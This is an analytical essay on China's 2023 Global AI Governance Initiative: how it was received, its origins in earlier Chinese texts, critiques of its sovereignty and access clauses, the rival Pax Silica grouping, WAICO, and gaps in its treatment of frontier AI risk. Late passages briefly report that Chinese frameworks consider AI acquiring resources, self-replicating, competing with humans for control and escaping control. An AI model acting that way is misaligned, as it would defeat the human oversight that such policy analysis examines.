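# How China's Global AI Governance Initiative has been received and criticised

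## What does the Initiative say, and why did it appear when it did?

The Global AI Governance Initiative is a short statement of principles on how countries should develop artificial intelligence and govern it together. Xi Jinping, China's president, announced it in Beijing on 18 October 2023. Later Chinese proposals led to a new intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, in July 2026.

Governments and analysts disagree about whether the Initiative is mainly a protest against American limits on chip sales to China, an offer to write common rules, or some of each. People also disagree about whether it deals seriously with the most capable AI models, and about how much support it has won outside China.

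### The document

Xi announced the Initiative in his keynote at the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for the overseas infrastructure and trade programme that China had begun ten years earlier. The speech, *Building an Open, Inclusive and Interconnected World For Common Development* (2023), lists eight steps to support that programme. The Initiative comes under the fifth, on science and technology, after a pledge to raise the number of joint laboratories to 100. Xi gave it one sentence and offered other countries dialogue in a second.

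The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is about two pages long. The official English version has a preamble followed by 11 proposals, and introduces them with the words "we would like to suggest". No other state signed it. It creates no legal obligations, even for China, and sets up no secretariat.

Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General and asked for it to be circulated to the General Assembly as a UN document, numbered A/78/565. Any member state can do this with a letter, and no vote follows, so the document number can give a false impression of the Initiative's standing. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), Zhang wrote that he was sending the text "for your reference". He filed it under five agenda items, including technology for sustainable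 development, information security and, less obviously, the ban on biological weapons.

The political weight of the text lies in four groups of proposals.

The first group concerns sovereignty. Countries that supply AI products or services abroad should "strictly abide by" the recipient country's laws. Taken literally, this means an American company that offered a chatbot in China would have to follow Chinese censorship rules, and a Chinese company in Europe would have to follow European privacy law. China also opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation" or interfering in another state's internal affairs and "social order". A later proposal asks for "full respect for differences in policies and practices" between countries. The text never uses the phrase "human rights", though it lists "democracy, and freedom" among humanity's common values.

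The language is sharper on access to AI. China says every country should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", regardless of its size, strength or social system, and that AI should be publicly available on open-source terms. The text names no country, but China uses it to object to "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold other countries back, and to disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is a common UN term for sanctions that a state imposes without Security Council approval.

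In *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance*, a guest column for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Sihao Huang read the passage as aimed at America's approach to technological competition. An editor's note called the open-source line "particularly awkward" because China's internet regulator had recently blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models.

One proposal contains most of the safety content. China wants a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", together with "tiered and category-based management", meaning that regulators would sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and check the riskier ones more strictly. It also wants developers to make their systems more explainable and predictable, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The Initiative does not define the risk levels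 or specify who would do the testing. Elsewhere, China asks states to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised crime, and asks the major powers in particular to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

The Initiative's last point is about developing countries. China wants to increase their "representation and voice" in AI governance and help them close the gap in both the technology and the ability to regulate it. The same paragraph contains the Initiative's only institutional idea. China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about setting up an international institution to govern AI, but does not propose a design for one or promise to join it.

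The rest covers privacy, bias, ethics review and the use of AI against climate change. Few governments would object to any of it.

### October 2023

The day before Xi's speech, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on China. The controls restrict sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, and of the machines that make them, by requiring companies to get a government licence first.

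The United States had introduced the first version on 7 October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) summarises the update, which was meant to close loopholes. The rules now covered any chip that exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. Chips for consumer products were exempt. Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries now needed licences too, in any country. The bureau also added 13 Chinese entities involved in advanced chips to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. It gave military reasons, saying that advanced AI could improve the speed and accuracy of military planning and help with electronic warfare and signals intelligence.

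On the day of the launch, a spokesperson for a different ministry, the Commerce Ministry, accused the United States of having "abused export control measures", China Daily reported. State media immediately linked the two events. The headline of Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contrasted China's "open approach" with a "US blockade".

Two international efforts led by Western governments were also about to produce results. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had agreed at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023 to work on common AI rules. On 30 October, its leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI (G7, 2023). The *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process* (European Commission, 2023) describes the code as voluntary. China is not a member of the G7 and did not help write either text.

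The other was the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, which opened on 1 November, two weeks after Xi's speech. It covered frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. China took part in this one, and joined the United States, the EU and others in declaring that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The Chinese delegation also used the meeting to promote the Initiative, as Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported.

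Huang called the timing "striking" and pointed out that in August Xi had already proposed an AI study group for BRICS, then made up of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. But the timing alone is weak evidence of motive, because much of the Initiative's wording dated from before that October.

### Where the wording came from

Much of the Initiative goes back to a paper on AI ethics that China submitted in Geneva on 16 November 2022, at a meeting on the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) already contains the demand that AI stay "always under the control of humans", the "tiered and categorized management" of risk, and the requirement that AI be traceable. The two texts nearly match in places, such as a sentence on the "responsibilities and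 power boundaries" of those who work on AI.

The complaint about other countries also appears near the end of the 2022 paper, where China opposes "exclusive groups" and the "malicious obstruction of other countries' technological development". The paper came out eleven months before the American export controls of October 2023, but less than six weeks after the first ones in October 2022. China therefore didn't come up with this language in response to the 2023 controls, though the language may have been about American rules from the start.

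Zhang Jun raised these themes in New York on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council met to discuss AI with Britain in the chair. The speech, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), was much blunter than the Initiative would be. Zhang said that "a certain developed country" was seeking technological hegemony and building "exclusive small clubs" to that end. Huang takes this as a thinly veiled attack on the United States and its semiconductor controls, and it is hard to see who else Zhang could have meant. The speech also contains the call for more "representation, voice" and decision-making rights for developing countries.

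Zhang also described the danger more vividly than the Initiative does. In his speech, he described AI as a "runaway wild horse" and asked that humans keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Initiative includes neither image, only the general phrase about human control.

Both earlier texts had left room for rules suited to each country's "national conditions". The October Initiative turned this into a separate principle of national sovereignty, which Huang expected to become a core tenet of Chinese AI diplomacy. Its call to release AI on open-source terms was also new. Zhang had spoken of the UN's "central coordinating role", but China now backed talks on a new institution.

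### China's own case

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on the day of the speech, gives the official explanation without mentioning chips. It argues that AI brings large opportunities and "hard-to-predict risks", that these need a global response, and that China is offering a "constructive approach" and "blueprints" for international rule-making. The spokesperson grouped the Initiative with Xi's Global Development Initiative, Global Security Initiative and Global Civilization Initiative, presenting it as part of a general Chinese vision of world order rather than a one-off technology policy.

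The spokesperson's list of "core components" is a little softer than the document. It keeps the line against "exclusive groups" but leaves out the principle of national sovereignty and the sentence on "unilateral coercive measures".

Ma Jihua, a Beijing industry analyst, put the fairness argument behind this more directly. Ma told Global Times that countries that lag behind in AI should take part in setting the rules "instead of being spectators" or having to live by rules that others wrote. That argument has force regardless of China's motives, since none of the G7's members is a developing country. Huang was wary of Beijing's aims but found the narrative "a powerful one" and thought that democracies had their own obligation to give developing countries a voice.

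### What followed

China still uses the Initiative as a reference text, and submitted it again to a UN commission on science and technology in November 2025, as *Contribution by China* (2025). Chinese sources also trace later documents to it. Li wrote in a state newspaper that a UN resolution of July 2024 embodied the Initiative's core principles (*UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation*, 2024).

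The claim is fair as far as help for developing countries goes, but the Initiative's sharpest phrases, "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", are missing from later texts. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) contains neither, and its closest wording is a concern about "actions inconsistent with international law". The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) also omit both phrases, even though China had much more control over those texts.

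The Initiative's English version uses "security" where earlier Chinese statements used "safety", but this was probably a translator's choice. The Chinese word, *ānquán*, covers both, and the English texts of 2024 and 2025 went back to "safety". Huang, who noticed the change, suggested that it could mark a turn towards more practical concerns.

The main dates, most of them from the ministry's own index of its AI documents, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, are these:

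- **1 July 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on AI capacity-building (training, infrastructure and technical help that enable a country to use and govern AI).
- **4 July 2024:** China publishes the Shanghai Declaration, which repeats much of the Initiative's language on testing, traceability and developing countries.
- **27 September 2024:** China issues a separate action plan on AI capacity-building.
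- **26 July 2025:** China publishes the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and, the same day, proposes a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), as Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported.
- **24 September 2025:** China adds an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative".
- **16 July 2026:** In Shanghai, 29 countries sign the agreement that founds WAICO, an "independent" intergovernmental body outside the UN, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026).
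- **6 November 2026:** China's legislature ratifies the WAICO agreement, as reported in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

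## Is it an answer to US export controls or a real offer on governance?

### What Western governments did

Western governments have said very little about the Initiative. The American, EU and Japanese governments do not seem to have published any assessment of the text, so the best guide to their views is how they have dealt with China on AI since its release.

Rishi Sunak's British government invited China to the Bletchley summit, and Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, attended. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, had wanted the government to reconsider the invitation because Beijing saw AI as a "means of state control and a tool for national security". Naoko Eto, a Japanese political scientist, recounts this in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives*, and adds that the United States and China agreed on 15 November to hold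 government talks on AI.

The American approach hardened under Donald Trump. His administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has little on diplomacy beyond countering "Chinese influence in international governance bodies", according to Basu (2026) in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment. Basu thinks the administration also made China's work easier by cutting the State Department's cyber diplomacy staff and pulling out of several international institutions at the start of 2026.

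Washington's main alternative for partner countries is Pax Silica, a non-binding grouping that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. The founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, and 25 signatories had joined by August 2026, according to The Next Web's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, was blunter at the Hudson Institute, where he described the grouping as part of a race in which the United States must ensure that "American-led systems are the global default".

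Pax Silica therefore competes with China for partners but offers few rival principles for governing AI. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean takes a fairly kind view of it but lists the usual complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and US-centric, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) summarise a closed-door discussion in July at which several participants asked what the grouping had to offer. Many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had recently held up the release of one such model, Anthropic's Fable 5.

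Reuters reported in August 2026 that the State Department had drafted a letter telling partners to choose a side (ChinaTechNews, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The draft was addressed to the signatories of an "AI Opportunity Statement", which the United States and 34 other countries had signed in June. It warned them that a place in Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The department had not dated or sent the draft, which named neither China nor WAICO. But a US official who spoke to Reuters anonymously explicitly objected to countries joining "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI".

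As of early December 2026, there seem to be no reports that the State Department sent the letter. In September, though, RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* described Washington as still signalling that countries might not be able to belong to both camps. Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both, was still in both in late October, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

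Meanwhile, the United States and nine Pax Silica partners signed another statement on supply chains, the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported plans for a $250 million fund and a $50 million cargo-checking project in Panama, though it was unclear who would pay for and monitor them.

### The case that China was positioning itself

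Analysts have been much more willing than governments to say what they think the Initiative is for, and many think it is mostly about the United States.

The argument that the Initiative is an answer to US export controls starts from its clauses on access. A 2024 article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the lines on "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" as an attempt to make American chip restrictions look illegitimate and to present China as a development partner for the Global South. That attempt can succeed even if no country adopts the rest of the text. Eto adds in a commentary for the Institute of Geoeconomics that China wrote the Initiative from the standpoint of developing countries, despite having cutting-edge technology. Eto suspects that Beijing sees writing AI rules as a competition in itself.

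China's choice of venue also fits this reading. It backed talks in the UN, where developing countries "call the shots", as Huang put it, unlike in the G7 or the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Basu goes further, describing the UN as a body that China "increasingly believes it can control".

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, from another Australian think tank, makes the case most harshly. It calls China's efforts "largely self-serving" and quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign models, talent, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage". If Gao is right, China's enthusiasm for openness should fade as its own AI catches up.

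I find that the most useful form of the argument, because it makes a prediction.

 It also leaves room for the possibility that China wanted better access and meant the rest of the text as well.

### Sovereignty and human rights

Another criticism of the sovereignty clause is that it protects governments from their own citizens. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 makes this case in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). He says Chinese multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty", roughly the idea that each state controls its own digital space, and that this leaves digital governance "functionally unencumbered by international human rights law".

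If the only test of an AI service were whether it obeys the law of the country where it runs, a chatbot that refuses to discuss a massacre would pass as long as the local government wants it to refuse. Users would have no outside standard to appeal to.

Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, connects this to China's domestic rules. A 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion of state power. Wang finds no matching commitment to free expression or access to information in China's international proposals. Huang notes that China had already discussed human rights in its 2022 paper on AI ethics.

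Part of this criticism has a fair answer, which is that every government expects foreign companies to obey its laws. An EU regulator that fined a Chinese app over privacy would be relying on the same principle. The Chinese text is slightly stricter on suppliers than the English one, since in Wang's translation it also has them "accepting their legal jurisdiction". But the critics object that the Initiative lacks a minimum standard that national law can't undercut. Its general references to "relevant international laws" and people's "rights and interests" don't supply one.

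Chinese models are also hard to reconcile with the sovereignty clause, which promises not to use AI to manipulate opinion abroad. Wang cites a China Media Project report on a Ugandan chatbot, built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model, that repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. This may be a side effect of rules written for Chinese users, but it means Chinese information controls can reach countries that never adopted them.

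### The case that China was making an offer

On the more favourable reading, the Initiative is a real offer on governance, even if China is also acting in its own interest. Roberts (2024) says in *China's ambitions for global AI governance* that Western states led most earlier efforts to set AI principles, sometimes with the specific aim of excluding China. Developing countries also had little part in the G7's work, and Huang thought it would be bad for both fairness and safety if the only forums open to them were dominated by China.

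Roberts also offers a different explanation of the timing. ChatGPT caught Beijing off guard in late 2022, and China blocked it and made domestic companies seek approval before releasing similar models to the public. Then AI governance became a priority for world leaders, and China risked being sidelined further. Roberts therefore calls China's efforts a "reactionary response". Chip controls play no part in this account, so the Initiative could be mainly a reaction to events other than export controls.

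The safety language is further evidence. Huang thought China's testing proposal closely resembled what the United States, Britain and the EU had suggested, and that shared security concerns could support cooperation of the kind that exists on climate and nuclear weapons. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, calls China's position "largely consistent" with the Bletchley Declaration, with an added emphasis on each country's right to its own path. Cai, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, oversells the Initiative by crediting it with "specific technical standards and operational norms", which the text does not contain. But Cai also concedes that China's international cooperation "lacks depth" and that the country has long lagged behind in building international mechanisms.

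The overlap probably doesn't prove much about sincerity, because it is easy to agree to good principles. Huang points out that in 2021 China signed a UNESCO declaration calling for an end to mass surveillance, a pledge that would have banned its own practices. The overlap matters more in practice, because two governments that distrust each other can still work from similar wording on testing.

A self-interested offer can still be a real one. Basu, a critic, compares China's aims with the way the United States shaped internet governance to suit both its values and its companies. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks WAICO's attraction is that it might give members AI capabilities they lack, and that analysts may be starting in the wrong place when they treat it as a body for setting norms. Blablová also thinks confusing American policies, such as the brief licensing of foreign access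 to Anthropic's models, could make China look like the steadier partner.

That is a limited defence. Blablová describes WAICO as mostly a "container" for projects China already runs with individual countries, and expects China to gain partners, support for its positions at the UN and new openings for Chinese AI. A government that needs training for its officials could know all this and still reasonably accept the offer.

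### Is the UN the right place?

In a September 2024 article for East Asia Forum, Roberts argues that the UN is unsuitable for many of the most pressing questions about AI, because AI is technical and has uses in almost every field, and because the UN suffers from "gridlock". This objection would apply even if China's offer were sincere. Roberts calls for China and the West to work together in a variety of institutions.

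Cai defended the UN in the same outlet that month, arguing that it represents everyone and can unite a field that competing groups have fragmented.

They are partly talking about different tasks. In the later *Interview with Huw Roberts* (Zhang, 2026), Roberts described capacity-building as highly suitable for the UN because of its legitimacy. Testing a new frontier model, by contrast, takes specialists, quick decisions and, above all, the consent of the United States and China. Tanner and colleagues report a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If those two disagreed, a vote of the other 191 member states wouldn't change much.

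The UN made some progress in July 2026, when all 193 members met in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which several participants saw the dialogue as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape the field. Others found it abstract, and it has a mandate to meet only once more. In the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Whatever China's motives, its emphasis on capacity-building is therefore close to what governments say they want.

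China argued for the UN in 2023 but founded WAICO outside it three years later, which complicates its case. Caster told CEIAS that China uses the language of "true multilateralism" to justify parallel institutions under its own leadership. Basu expects China to use WAICO to agree positions before taking them to the UN. Both could be right, and neither account fits well with Cai's view of the UN as a cure for fragmentation.

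### Testing the clauses

One way to compare the readings is to ask whom each clause binds, and whether it has cost China anything.

In 2023, only the complaint about exclusive groups and coercive measures was plainly aimed at other countries. It now applies to China too. According to the Reuters story in ChinaTechNews, China has used its near-monopolies over critical minerals as a weapon in the tariff war with the United States. AI hardware depends on those minerals. The clause has no exception for retaliation, so it would apply even if Beijing argued that it was retaliating.

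Giving developing countries more say also asks little of China. It would dilute the influence of the G7 far more than China's.

Several other clauses would restrain China if it followed them, and its record on these is poor:

- **Disinformation:** The Lowy Institute article says that the Chinese government has used AI to produce disinformation, including during Taiwan's election in January 2024. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it might not accept that the clause on "other countries" applies.
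- **Military AI:** China asked major powers to be prudent, but declined to endorse a blueprint for responsible military use that dozens of countries backed in Seoul in September 2024, as Wang notes. At the next summit, in Spain in early 2026, China and the United States both stayed out of the joint declaration.
- **Discrimination:** Wang cites an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report that China uses language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities.

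China has shown at least some sign of following through at home on testing and standards. In November 2023, Gao Lin, an official at China's internet regulator, proposed at a conference that the Initiative serve as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. This suggests the Initiative was not written purely for foreign audiences, though one conference proposal is only weak evidence.

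The open-source clause is the part of the initiative most likely to have cost China money. Chinese companies have released many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, argues that this strips the companies of pricing power, because nobody can charge a lasting premium for something others can copy. The result, she writes, is impressive technology with "almost no visible profit". But she also sees a strategy for taking market share from American rivals, and the models have spread widely. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, The Next Web reports, against 418 million for Google's Gemma models across 2026. The cost is real, but Chinese companies bear most of it, and they have commercial reasons to do so.

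The promise to help developing countries has cost the state less. The Strategist reports that Xi pledged 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years. That is about 1,000 a year for the whole developing world.

### What each reading predicts

If the Initiative is mainly positioning, China is likely to avoid agreements that others wrote, prefer forums where many members support it, and resist outside checks on its own conduct. If it is a serious offer, China is likely to spend money on other countries' AI capacity and accept at least some rules it finds inconvenient.

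Open models, training courses, UN resolutions and a great deal of attention to developing countries would be expected under either reading. These make up most of what China has done since 2023, so most of its record isn't evidence for one reading over the other.

China's refusals to join other agreements support the view that the initiative is positioning. Besides rejecting the military blueprint, China declined to sign an agreement at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Roberts thought this could show reluctance to engage with efforts that neither China nor the UN leads. Wang notes that China also stayed out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The refusals are only moderate evidence, since the treaty centres on human rights and democracy, which China was unlikely to accept from a European body.

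The Bletchley summit and the disappearance of the Initiative's sharpest phrases from later official texts both suggest that protest against the export controls was not its main purpose. If it had been, China would probably have kept protesting while the controls remained. The complaint still appears in state media. In November 2026, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused Pax Silica members of building an "exclusive small circle" and "blockading the AI supply chain".

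The two readings differ most over whether China will keep sharing models that other countries badly want. Gao's account implies that China will become less open once it needs less foreign technology, while the favourable account implies that it will stay open. In August 2026 Reuters reported, in a story that ChinaTechNews carried, that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some leading Chinese models. Participants in the July discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise had already noticed a shift towards staged releases, which they attributed to commercial pressure. New limits would support Gao's view but not prove it, because security concerns could also explain them, as they did when Washington restricted American models.

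## Does it say enough about the risks of the most advanced AI?

### What is missing

Critics can fairly call the Initiative vague, though most diplomatic texts are. When Huang quoted its line about "tiered and category-based" management, the editor added "whatever that means!" A more precise criticism is that its proposals on testing and human control did not single out frontier AI, set a threshold for stricter treatment, specify who would do the testing, require developers to report incidents, or set consequences for ignoring the proposals.

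Suppose a company plans to release an open-weight model next week, and its staff discover that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. What would the Initiative require the company to do?

The Initiative sets no specific requirements for a company developing an advanced AI model. It suggests that countries "promote the establishment of" a testing system, which would still have to be built. Even then, the company couldn't tell from the Initiative whether its model belonged in the top risk tier, because the Initiative sets no threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training or a score on a test of biological skills. It also doesn't say who would do the testing, so the company would end up judging its own product after spending a great deal of money on it.

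The company wouldn't have to tell anyone what its staff had found, so a rival about to release a similar model would get no warning. If the company went ahead anyway, it would face no penalty under the Initiative, and no government would have to investigate.

Leaving out frontier AI causes a different problem. Regulators can judge many AI products by their use, and check a tool that reads X-rays more strictly than one that recommends films. But a frontier model has no single use, and its developers may learn what it can do only after training it, so someone has to examine the model itself before release.

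The Initiative's line about human control doesn't help much against deliberate misuse, because a misused model does exactly what its user wants. China called for joint work against misuse by terrorists but asked nothing specific of developers. It also called for making AI available to the public on open-source terms, which would be bad advice for a model that terrorists could misuse, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The Initiative has no rule for deciding which proposal takes priority when they conflict.

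### Safety or security?

The official English version of the Initiative uses "security" where the Chinese original has *ānquán*, which covers both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" usually refers to harm from the system itself, such as a model that acts against its operators' wishes, while "AI security" more often refers to attackers or to threats against a state.

Huang was right to be cautious about reading a policy change into that choice, because later translations are inconsistent even within one document. On the title page of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, *ānquán* is translated as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. In July 2026 Xi asked how to ensure "security" when algorithms take part in decisions, according to the official English version, *Joining Hands to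 Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026). The newsletter Sinocism used "safety" for the same word in its edited machine translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026).

The English word is therefore poor evidence of what China intended, and what officials mean by the Chinese word matters more. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology analyst who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Graylin concludes that regulators still care mainly about whether AI output follows state content rules. A model could pass such a check and still help someone make a virus.

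### The comparison with Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration, which China joined two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, also had no legal force, so a fair comparison should hold both to the same standard.

| | The Initiative | Bletchley Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters at launch | China | 28 countries, including China, and the EU |
| Legal force | None | None |
| Frontier AI | Not mentioned | The main subject |
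| Dangers named | "Unpredictable risks", misuse by terrorists and criminals | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Threshold | None | None, only a general description of frontier models |
| Testing | A system based on risk levels, with no named tester | Mainly the responsibility of frontier developers |
| Incident reports | Not required | Not required |
| Consequences | None | None |
| Next step | UN talks on an institution | More summits and a research network |

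Neither the Initiative nor the Bletchley Declaration would have stopped the company with the virus-making model, so critics who fault the Initiative for lacking penalties or a threshold should fault the declaration too. The declaration is better, though, because it covers the kind of model the company built and makes clear that the company has a special duty to test it.

China signed the declaration, so a refusal to discuss frontier AI can't explain the gap either. The occasion may have mattered more, because Xi launched the Initiative at a summit on infrastructure and trade, mostly for developing countries, while Britain had called its meeting specifically to discuss frontier models.

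Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing that studies AI safety, offered a broader defence on a Carnegie Council podcast in 2024. Ng said that China was "much more active on AI safety than many Western commentators might suppose", and cited the Initiative as evidence alongside domestic rules, technical research and the views of leading scientists. Tse said that China already required some AI providers to register their systems and undergo security assessments. If regulators became worried about models that help people make harmful chemicals, he said, they could add a test for this to the existing checks.

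This is a good answer to the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety, but a weaker defence of the Initiative, because Ng and Tse were describing what China did at home. They also acknowledged its limits. Ng said that Chinese companies had been more passive than Western ones about frontier risks, and that the government was not yet using its algorithm registry against them.

### From 2023 to 2026

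China's safety language has become much more specific since then, but mostly in documents written for use at home.

The clearest examples are the three editions of TC260's framework. The committee issued the first two to implement the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), so it is reasonable to treat them as part of the Initiative's development. In the first edition, from September 2024, the committee would not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a governing principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) also found that this edition covered catastrophic risks and open-source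 models in more detail than the first.

In the third edition of its framework, published in September 2026, TC260 warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that people might be unable to foresee or control how fast and in what direction it develops. An appendix gives principles for grading risks, which the Initiative had called for but not supplied. Another covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. But TC260 still describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority, and the framework is guidance rather than law.

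China has moved more slowly on binding rules. A 2025 revision of its Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter. New guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned frontier risks only briefly. The regulator's May 2026 guidelines on agents go further. According to The Straits Times, they call on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a risk.

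In December 2024, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and other Chinese companies signed their own commitments to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously and be more transparent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) describes these commitments as self-regulation. By early 2025, 17 companies had endorsed them, according to AI Safety in China.

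The lack of a testing body is a harder problem. In February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a summit in Paris. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. The English name suggests a single body, but CnAISDA is closer to a network, and its Chinese name translates as a "research network" on AI development and safety.

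Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Shanghai report, thinks foreign observers may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. Triolo describes a growing division of labour in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, while institutes in Beijing work on which risks to test for. But the laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be testing its competitors' models. Triolo also found little public evidence that it has the legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release. Perhaps nobody outside the company has a clear right to test the virus-making model, even though China has people who could do it.

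China's international texts have changed less. The opening of the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's 2024 declaration commits supporters to "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness" in AI development. The July 2025 Action Plan added information-sharing and emergency response to the Initiative's ideas on testing, but again set no threshold and named no tester.

Xi's speech in July 2026 was a bigger change in tone. He called for "early warning and emergency response systems" to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. Near the end, he separately said that countries should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026) combined the two statements, reporting that the warning systems were meant for AI that evades human control. The official English is less specific, and the summary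 *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) omits the sentence on loss of control.

WAICO's founding agreement, signed the day before, seems even less specific about safety than the Initiative. The members want AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications, a mostly post-Soviet group, lists safe AI among WAICO's objectives. But the main functions it lists are technical standards, compatibility between systems and support for open source. They do not include testing dangerous models.

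### How seriously does Beijing take the worst risks?

Xi's remarks impressed some people who had been sceptical of Chinese safety talk. One leading safety researcher joked to Triolo that the remarks "could have been written by me". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, or a preference for domestic technology.

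Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing for the same forum, attributed the change to the progress of Chinese AI models. Lu wrote that officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged behind. Now that these models are approaching the frontier, Lu argued, officials have more reason to address the danger and more to gain abroad from being seen to do so. Lu did not claim to know whether they would act.

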